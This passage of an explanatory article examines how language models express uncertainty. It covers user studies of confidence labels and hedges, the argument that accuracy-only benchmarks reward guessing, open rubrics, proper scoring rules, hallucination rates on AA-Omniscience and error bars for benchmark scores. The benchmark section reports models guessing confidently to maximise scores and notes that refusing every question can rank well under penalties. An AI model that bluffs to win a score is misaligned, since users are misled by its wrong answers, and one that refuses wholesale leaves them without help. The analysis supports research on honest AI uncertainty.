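In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, and varied the length of the explanation. People's confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure" for all three models.

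People's trust also rose with the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" least. But the extra text didn't help them spot errors. Across the three models, their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. People may therefore trust a chatbot that explains itself at length more than its answers justify.

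The participants saw each level of wording regardless of the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match that confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" matched 0.65 to 0.75, and "sure" matched anything above 0.75. On these judgments, the discrimination gap shrank by 65% for GPT-3.5, 35% for PaLM 2 and 51% for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap shrank by 71% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for PaLM 2, and people's calibration error for GPT-4o mini fell below the model's own.

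These are probably the best results that three levels of wording could achieve, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same judgments used to measure the results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, people's AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203, so the improvement was a little over half of that in the table. On the other hand, no participant used a system whose wording was consistently honest. People might have paid more attention to "not sure" if they had found over weeks of use that it went with mistakes.

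Designers who turn a score into words have to choose the words carefully. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people would rely on an answer that followed various phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". "Pretty sure" and "pretty confident" were 32 points apart despite their similar wording. As Steyvers and colleagues point out, this was a simulated trivia task without real model answers, so people had little except the phrase to base their decision on.

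### From doubting an answer to finding a better one

Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants for their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions. Matched wording made people better at judging the model but no better at answering. They could tell when an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know enough to find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

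Warnings are more useful to people who can look things up. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group worked without AI. The others saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023, selected so that exactly half were wrong. For two of these groups, the researchers began half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

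| Participants' accuracy | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Questions the AI got right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nine points. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI, and they did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong. The AI was right on half of the yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance, so the comparison with no AI is harsh and the effect of the hedges is more informative.

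Kim and colleagues placed the hedges in this experiment at random, on right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were right. People probably did better because the hedges made them more careful, which helped when half the answers were wrong. With a more accurate AI, the same hedges could do harm by making people doubt right answers.

An exploratory part of the results makes it possible to estimate when a hedge is worth adding. Among people who saw first-person hedges, a hedge on a wrong answer raised their accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of $g = 8.4$ points. A hedge on a right answer lowered it from about 92.9% to 89.2%, a loss of $l = 3.7$ points. If a share $q$ of the hedged answers are wrong, hedging helps on balance when $qg > (1-q)l$, or

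$$q > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

First-person hedges help overall only if at least about 31% of the hedged answers are wrong. Impersonal hedges had larger effects, a gain of 15.2 points when the answer was wrong and a loss of 11.7 when it was correct, so at least 43% of the hedged answers would have to be wrong. These figures are rough because the underlying averages have standard errors of several points. In Tomani and colleagues' trivia results, about 40% of the least certain quarter of answers were wrong. If people reacted as they did here, hedging those answers in the first person would help a little, and hedging them impersonally would do slight harm. As with filters, reaching 31% gets harder as models improve.

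First-person hedges also made people less inclined to use the system, with their average rating falling from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. This gives companies a commercial reason to leave the hedges out. Microsoft still recommends this kind of wording in its design guidance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that developers should test them on their own users.

### Scores for whole answers, steps and words

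A long answer can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others, and it seems natural to mark the doubtful ones. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether this helps. Their 192 participants, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. Everyone saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web. The only difference was in how they saw uncertainty, with 48 people in each group:

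- no uncertainty display
- one score for the whole response, shown as a bar
- a score for each reasoning step, in a diagram of arguments for and against the answer
- a score for each word, shown as red shading.

The word-level display made people agree with the AI more often, on 73.0% of questions compared with 67.4% without any display. Agreement rose from 82.7% to 88.6% when the AI was right and from 51.7% to 57.3% when it was wrong. These increases are nearly equal, so the shading did not visibly help people tell which answers to reject. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, the effects on people's accuracy cancelled out. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, the same increases would have raised accuracy by almost five percentage points, but only because people would have agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

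Most words in a fluent answer are easy to predict, so a wrong answer may have only a few words shaded red and look as though it has been checked. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, while others called it distracting.

The step-level display did not change agreement, but it reduced checking. People clicked links on 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7%, down from 34.2%. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside evidence. People in this group still searched more often when the AI was wrong (33.9% of questions) than when it was right (15.7%). The drop in checking is harmless if the checks people skipped were mostly of right answers, but it's hard to say from these results how many were.

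None of the uncertainty displays reliably changed accuracy. People answered correctly 65.7% of the time without a display, 64.8% with word-level scores, 64.6% with step-level scores and 61.7% with a single score. The single score and the step-level scores made people less confident in their own answers. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the questions right.

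The results don't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because the displays also differed in their uncertainty measures and visual design. The whole-response and step scores were percentages stated by the model, with the step scores adjusted further, while the word scores came from token probabilities. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences as realistic, since each level of detail calls for its own method. They did not calibrate the scores or select them for quality, because they wanted to reproduce what current systems would show. The experiment therefore tests displays a developer could easily build, and much better scores might have had a different effect.

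Its results also differ from some earlier ones. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that in previous trials, word-level cues reduced overreliance and often slowed people down, but did not reliably help them rely on the AI in the right cases. Experiments therefore conflict on whether marking words makes people trust an AI more or less, but neither result means that people make better decisions.

The contrast with Kim and colleagues is harder to explain, because the two experiments used very similar tasks. One difference is how much participants initially trusted the AI. Without any hedges or scores, Kim and colleagues' participants accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers in 2023. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants accepted about half, and many said they already knew that chatbots make mistakes, so they would learn less from a warning. The samples and questions also differed, so initial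 trust is only a partial explanation.

### Labels in an ordinary chat window

The largest experiment on confidence labels found very small effects. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults one screenshot of a chatbot conversation about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. In the medical version, the right answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily for the blood-pressure drug labetalol, and the wrong one gave 500 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence in the reply.

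On average, people rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and answers labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The label had about the same effect on right and wrong answers. A label that matched the model's real reliability would therefore have improved people's judgments only slightly. A difference of 0.15 points probably wouldn't stop many people from taking the wrong dose, although the experiment measured only their impressions.

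Steyvers and colleagues found a much stronger response to wording than Warren and colleagues did, probably because their participants could compare 40 answers with different levels of confidence, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer. Regular chatbot users are in some ways closer to the participants who saw 40 answers, but they also have tasks other than estimating probabilities.

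People may also disagree about what a label means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29, who variously took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. That person would skip the check when the score was high, even if the score was well calibrated.

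In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the AI's uncertainty to them changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on it. A simple definition of the percentage might still help, since Warren and colleagues' interviewees seemed to lack one.

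When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer had been right, the confidence indicators no longer affected their trust, except that it fell further if a wrong answer had come with high confidence. The researchers therefore suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But a system that often reports low confidence in right answers will lead people to check them needlessly or learn to ignore the warning.

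### What people do outside experiments

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users, and about 95% said they checked chatbots' answers at least some of the time. They most often looked for more information online or reviewed the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods, although 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice.

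A smaller survey in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) covered 75 medical and research professionals, 23 of them physicians. In late 2024, 37 respondents reported having encountered a medical hallucination. Asked how they dealt with such errors, 51 people, or 85% of those who answered, said they compared the output with outside sources. When asked to suggest safeguards, ten mentioned manual checking, eight mentioned human supervision and only five mentioned confidence scores or indicators. The sample is too small and mixed to represent doctors, but the responses give no sign that these professionals waited for a confidence score before checking an output.

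People probably overstate how much they check sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had based between 64% and 72% of their answers on reading the linked sources, but they had clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading a link's title as reading the source.

Records of real conversations avoid this problem but have others. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify users' replies in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. In about 369,000 of these, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of those cases.

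Users asked for support or disputed an answer slightly more often when the answer contained words of uncertainty. After adjusting for topic, model and answer length, Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of users who asked for support to users who simply carried on was 10% higher for hedged answers. For example, a ratio of 20 to 100 without a hedge would correspond to 22 to 100 with one. The ratio for disputes was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a request for technical help, hedges were associated with more requests for support but fewer disputes.

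The hedges were not assigned at random, so the increase may come from the kinds of questions that get hedged answers. The transcripts also omit clicks and outside searches, so a user who looked up a drug dose without mentioning it counts as having accepted the answer.

Hedges may have little effect partly because they are so common. Biswas and Lin found words of uncertainty in 62% of the replies from Grok, xAI's chatbot. If a fifth of all Grok's replies were wrong and all the wrong ones were hedged, about two-thirds of the hedged replies would still be right. A user who checked every hedged reply would spend most of the effort confirming correct answers.

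## Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Whether a chatbot admits doubt depends partly on how its developers test it. They compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. Kalai and three colleagues argue in a *Nature* article of April 2026 that scoring by accuracy favours models that guess. Three of the four did the work at OpenAI, so the criticism comes from inside the industry.

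### A blank counts as a mistake

On most benchmarks, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. This is the case $L = 0$ in the threshold rule for withholding answers. Guessing therefore never lowers the score, and it raises the expected score whenever the guess could be right.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets about 10 more right and scores about 70%, but gives about 30 wrong answers. A developer who keeps the model with the higher accuracy will keep the one that guesses. Developers also use such scores to choose training data and algorithms, so the preference for guessing can build up without anyone intending it.

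Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They tested the models first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction that errors would not be penalized.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
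| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks ahead on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. Deducting even a tenth of a point for each error would reverse the order. The instruction also reversed it, because GPT-5-mini then guessed at nearly everything. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong ones by 55.9, so fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was right. By abstaining, GPT-5-mini had missed few right answers, but enough to rank below o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports slightly different figures but the same pattern, with an accuracy of 24% and an error rate of 75% for o4-mini, and 22% and 26% for GPT-5-mini.

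Kalai and colleagues checked how common this scoring was in ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice science and general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from dozens of fields). The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors, so a plausible made-up answer could still score higher than "I don't know".

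Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and some less prominent tests do reward restraint. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose correct answer is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues are concerned with the scores that developers advertise, and adding another specialised hallucination test would not change those scores.

The survey shows an incentive to guess, but not how strongly it has shaped any particular model. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules, but *Honesty over Accuracy* did, using five models and five penalties. The penalty used in training changed how often a model abstained. So selecting models by accuracy probably makes them guess more, though nobody outside the companies can say how much of a given chatbot's guessing comes from it.

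### Where the wrong answers come from

Scoring may explain why models keep guessing, but not where their plausible wrong answers come from. Kalai and colleagues trace these answers to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They show mathematically that errors arise even if every sentence in that text is true.

The argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, to be sorted into the two kinds. Any language model can do the sorting: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

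$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is as a predictor of text, and pretraining tends to make it small. Spelling follows patterns, so models sort it well and rarely misspell, but they can only sort birthdays they have seen because birthdays follow no pattern.

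How often a model meets a fact it hasn't seen can be estimated with an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the items in a large sample turned up exactly once, then the chance that the next item will be entirely new is also about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. Let $sr$ be the share of the $N$ training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. Then, with 99% probability,

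$$\text{err} \ge sr - \frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, which is 364 for a birthday. With a billion training examples and $sr = 0.2$, the two middle terms come to about 0.01 together, so a pretrained model with a small $\delta$ should be wrong about birthdays at least 19% of the time. Kalai and colleagues' proof relies on the fact that training carries no information about an unseen birthday. The right date might as well be drawn at random after training has finished.

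The bound is a minimum and doesn't cover facts that appear many times. As one would expect, models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. But they have often invented books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than a database would.

### Stating the penalty in the question

They propose telling the model how its answers will be scored. An "open rubric" adds a sentence to each question that gives the penalty for a wrong answer or, equivalently, the credit for abstaining. If the penalty is 3 points, for example, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, the sentence is an instruction to make its best guess. Benchmark designers could add this sentence to existing tests.

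Some student exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that preceded the *Nature* article, lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. Students taking those exams knew the rule, whereas most earlier tests of hallucination applied a penalty without stating it in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best under some scoring rules and a model that usually guesses scores best under others, so developers can keep arguing about which rule is fair. If the question states the penalty, a single model can score best at every penalty level, because it can adjust how readily it answers.

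In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They asked four models the SimpleQA questions: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With this method, the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. In the table, each arrow points from the model's score without this check to its score with it.

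| | Plain question, no penalty (accuracy) | Plain question, penalty 1 | Open rubric, no penalty | Open rubric, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

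A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. The check looks better when judged by error rates, which can be calculated from the first two columns because a score with a penalty of 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of the questions and right answers from 71% to 61%.

Most of this reversal comes from applying the penalty, whether or not the question mentions it. With a penalty of 1, the check already improves the score on the plain questions. Stating the penalty also lets the model adapt, which raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 adapted in the other direction, guessing more when told that wrong answers carried no penalty. It was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 on the plain questions, but only 4 points less accurate when both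 models were told this. Most of the original gap therefore came from Claude abstaining more often.

Abstaining makes no sense when errors carry no penalty, so for open rubrics without a penalty, Kalai and colleagues changed the check and had the model pick the better of its two answers. Gemini 3 Pro's rise from 0.71 to 0.73 in that column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

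Kalai and colleagues also tried penalties of 3 and 9. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the check still improved their scores. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both settings, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can be told the penalty for an error and still answer when it should abstain.

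### Scoring the confidence itself

An open rubric shows only which side of a threshold a model's confidence falls on. A test could instead ask for a number with each answer and score the number. A scoring rule is called proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really assigns to being right. The Brier score is proper. If the model's answer is right with probability $p$ and it states a confidence of $c$, its expected penalty is

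$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. Both bluffing and false modesty cost points.

The Brier score is closely related to open rubrics. Take Terven and colleagues' scoring rule, with $1-\tau$ points for a right answer and a loss of $\tau$ for a wrong one. A model with confidence $c$ answers at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at every threshold above it. If the answer is wrong, its average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

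$$\int_0^c \tau\,d\tau = \frac{c^2}{2}.$$

If the answer is right, the model misses out on $1-\tau$ points at each value of $\tau$ where it abstains, for an average loss of $(1-c)^2/2$ across all values of $\tau$. Both results are half the Brier penalty. If the model would act on the confidence it states, asking for one honest confidence estimate therefore tests it at every penalty, with much less computation than repeating the question with different rubrics.

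Humanity's Last Exam records models' stated confidence, but it reports calibration error, which is not a proper score. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model attaching 0% confidence to every answer would have a calibration error of zero if all its answers were wrong and the worst possible error if they were all right. They would rather have a model withhold an answer in which it has low confidence, particularly from users who disregard warnings, and the experiments on hedging and labels suggest that many users do.

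The Brier score handles the second of these models correctly but not the first. A model that chooses its answer as well as its confidence could give an answer that is certain to be false, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would receive a penalty of 0.25. Adding a point for each right answer removes this incentive to answer wrongly. If the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right, $p$, the expected score is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

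### What "hallucination rate" means on AA-Omniscience

The best-known current test that penalises wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't look anything up. The prompt instructs them to be clear when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This is only part of an open rubric, because it ranks the outcomes but doesn't state how many points each one earns or loses.

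Another model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}},$$

so the penalty for an error is 1 and a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

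This is the share of questions the model answered wrongly out of those it failed to answer correctly. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of the model's answers that are wrong, which can be far lower.

The latest rates differ widely among leading models. The October rates come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November rates from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

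| Model and effort | Month in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest rate in the table, yet only Claude Fable 5.2 is more accurate. Google's models show that a leading model can have a low rate. The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Such a large drop in guessing, with little change in knowledge, suggests that developers can control much of the guessing through training.

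A high hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives many wrong answers. On Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best main score, 67, and the best accuracy, 79%. The difference between the two means that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, here 21% of the total, so it must be about 57%. Kalai and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all questions, which makes it about 12%.

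Conversely, a low rate doesn't mean that a model answers many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by present standards, has the third-lowest rate on the current page, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found a rate of only 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku in 2025, but its accuracy was 16%. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, more than it answered correctly.

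Companies also use the phrase "hallucination rate" for their own tests. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave a rate of 4.2% in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2% a few hours later. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model was 51%. Nobody could compare these numbers without knowing which questions and which denominator OpenAI had used.

Abstention now also counts towards a headline ranking, which is roughly what Kalai and colleagues asked for. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If the index simply adds these two parts, a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model with Claude Fable 5.2's results turned one abstention in every 100 questions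 into a right answer. Its accuracy would rise by one point, adding 0.10 to the index. But its 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60% and subtract 0.14. The main AA-Omniscience score doesn't have this flaw, because a right answer always adds a point.

### Unstated stakes, empty refusals and partial doubt

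Chatbot users rarely say how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated penalty are closer to ordinary use. Inventing a meaning for an acronym is usually harmless, but overstating an elevator's weight limit could be dangerous, and a good assistant should see the difference without being told. In the published rules for its models, OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but it doesn't say by how much.

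This objection is strongest for general chatbots. The developer of a pharmacy service can put the penalty in the system message, the standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation, so users never need to see it. A general chatbot has to infer the stakes. Kalai and colleagues suggest testing this with hidden penalties suited to each question, though they expect disagreement about how bad each error is. Doing well on open rubrics would show that a model can adjust its caution, but it would take a separate test to show whether the model picks the right level unprompted.

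Some tasks may not need a penalty for errors. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful elsewhere, for example in writing new code. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues instead propose adding penalties to SWE-bench. Both positions seem reasonable, because a failed repair does little harm if an automatic test rejects it within seconds, but a subtle fault that passes the tests can do more harm than no repair.

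Penalties also make it possible to score well by refusing to answer. Jackson and colleagues calculated that a model which refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 they tested, because only three scored above zero. None of the 36 came close to refusing everything, and even the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions. The best score is now 67, so a model that refused every question would no longer rank near the top.

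Jackson and colleagues suggest halving the penalty in a future version. A model that refused every question would still score 0, but more of the other models would score above it. Testing at several penalties, including zero, would be more thorough. To score well at all of them, a model would have to answer many questions correctly when errors aren't penalized and avoid always guessing when the penalty is high. A high score at a single severe penalty should not count for much, because refusing everything is a bad strategy only if the model could gain points by answering.

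Partial doubt is harder to grade. If the correct date is 30 September, "sometime in autumn" is true and may be all the user needs, but it doesn't fit well into any of the three usual categories (right, wrong and no answer). AA-Omniscience has a fourth category for answers such as "25" when the correct figure is 24.8. But its grading instructions also include a reply that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". Ginet is correct, yet the grader must mark the reply as not attempted. The model therefore gets no credit for narrowing the answer to two people, and it would have received no penalty if both names had been wrong.

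In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues call their three categories a "false trichotomy" but defend them as better than two. That defence is fair for questions with one short answer. For longer replies, a test would have to score each claim and the doubt attached to it, which no single penalty can do. Asking for a percentage would help with the example of the two philosophers but not with "sometime in autumn", where the doubt takes the form of a vaguer claim.

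### Two kinds of calibration

Kalai and colleagues say that a model that doesn't hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This seems to contradict the case for calibrated confidence, but they mean calibration as a predictor of text, which is the $\delta$ in their bounds. The bounds imply that a model with $\delta$ close to zero must make errors about facts it hasn't learned, and that it can avoid those errors only if $\delta$ is large.

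Suppose that 90% of texts about when obscure people were born give a date and 10% say that the date is unknown. A well-calibrated predictor must reproduce these proportions. For a person it has never read about, it gives dates a total probability of 90%, spread evenly over the year, and almost every date it writes is wrong. A model that always writes "unknown" is a much better source of information because it makes no errors, but it imitates the texts very poorly. It gives a probability of 100% to an answer that appears in only 10% of them, so its $\delta$ is 0.9.

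A confidence score has to match how often the model's answers are right, not how often people write such answers. The second model could give its best guess at the birthday a 1 in 365 chance of being correct and be perfectly calibrated. A model that answered only when it was certain, and was always right, would also be calibrated in this sense. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system of this kind, which combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to any question these can't answer.

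The two kinds of calibration coincide in multiple-choice tests, where the next token is the answer and its probability can serve as a confidence score. Charts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, reprinted in the preprint, show that these probabilities matched the model's accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. Training a model to stop imitating text may therefore also make this confidence score less reliable for users.

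## How much a benchmark score varies between runs

Most benchmarks score one reply per question. If a model would answer a question correctly in half of its attempts, the benchmark records either a success or a failure, depending on which reply came up. A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing but doesn't solve this problem, because it also depends on that one reply.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark as an experiment with two sources of randomness. The questions are a sample of all the questions that could test the same skill, and each reply is a sample from the model's answer distribution.

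### Chance from the questions and chance from the answers

Suppose a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$. If a benchmark has $N$ questions and the model answers each one $K$ times, the variance of its mean score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{N} + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{NK}.$$

The term with $\text{Var}(p_i)$ is the question variance. It comes from differences in difficulty between questions, since another set of $N$ questions might have been easier or harder. The other term is the answer variance, which arises because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The quantity $p_i(1-p_i)$ is zero when the model is always right or always wrong and peaks at 0.25 when $p_i = 0.5$. Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the answer variance, while adding questions reduces both.

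For example, a benchmark might have 30 questions, like the widely used 2024 AIME maths competition. If $p_i$ is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the other half, the expected score is 70%, $\text{Var}(p_i)$ is 0.04 and the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is 0.17. With one answer per question, the variance of the score is (0.04 + 0.17)/30 = 0.007. The standard error is the square root of this, or 8.4 percentage points.

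| Answers per question | Standard error, counting the choice of questions | Standard deviation when rerunning the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 4 | 5.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 16 | 4.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Unlimited | 3.7 points | 0 |

Sampling sixteen answers per question instead of one halves the standard error, but sampling more barely reduces it further. With one answer per question, the gap between two runs of the same model has a standard deviation of 10.6 points (7.5 × √2), or about three questions. A developer could easily mistake a gap of that size for progress.

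Which column to use depends on what the score is meant to show. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The right-hand column gives the error for the benchmark's own questions, and the middle column gives it for similar questions. NIST's summary, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider set of questions. Most people who read a maths score want to know how well the model does maths in general, so they need the larger error in the middle column.

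### Comparing two models

Miller recommends comparing models question by question on the same test. The variance of the difference between models A and B is then

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B),$$

and the covariance is usually positive because models tend to find the same questions hard. Suppose a second model has probabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 where the first has 0.9 and 0.5, which makes it 10 points better on every question. The standard error of the measured difference depends on both the questions and the number of answers:

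| | One answer per question | Sixteen answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Each model gets different questions | 11.1 points | 5.7 points |
| Both models get the same questions | 9.8 points | 2.5 points |

A difference usually counts as significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. Reliably detecting this 10-point gap would require both shared questions and repeated answers.

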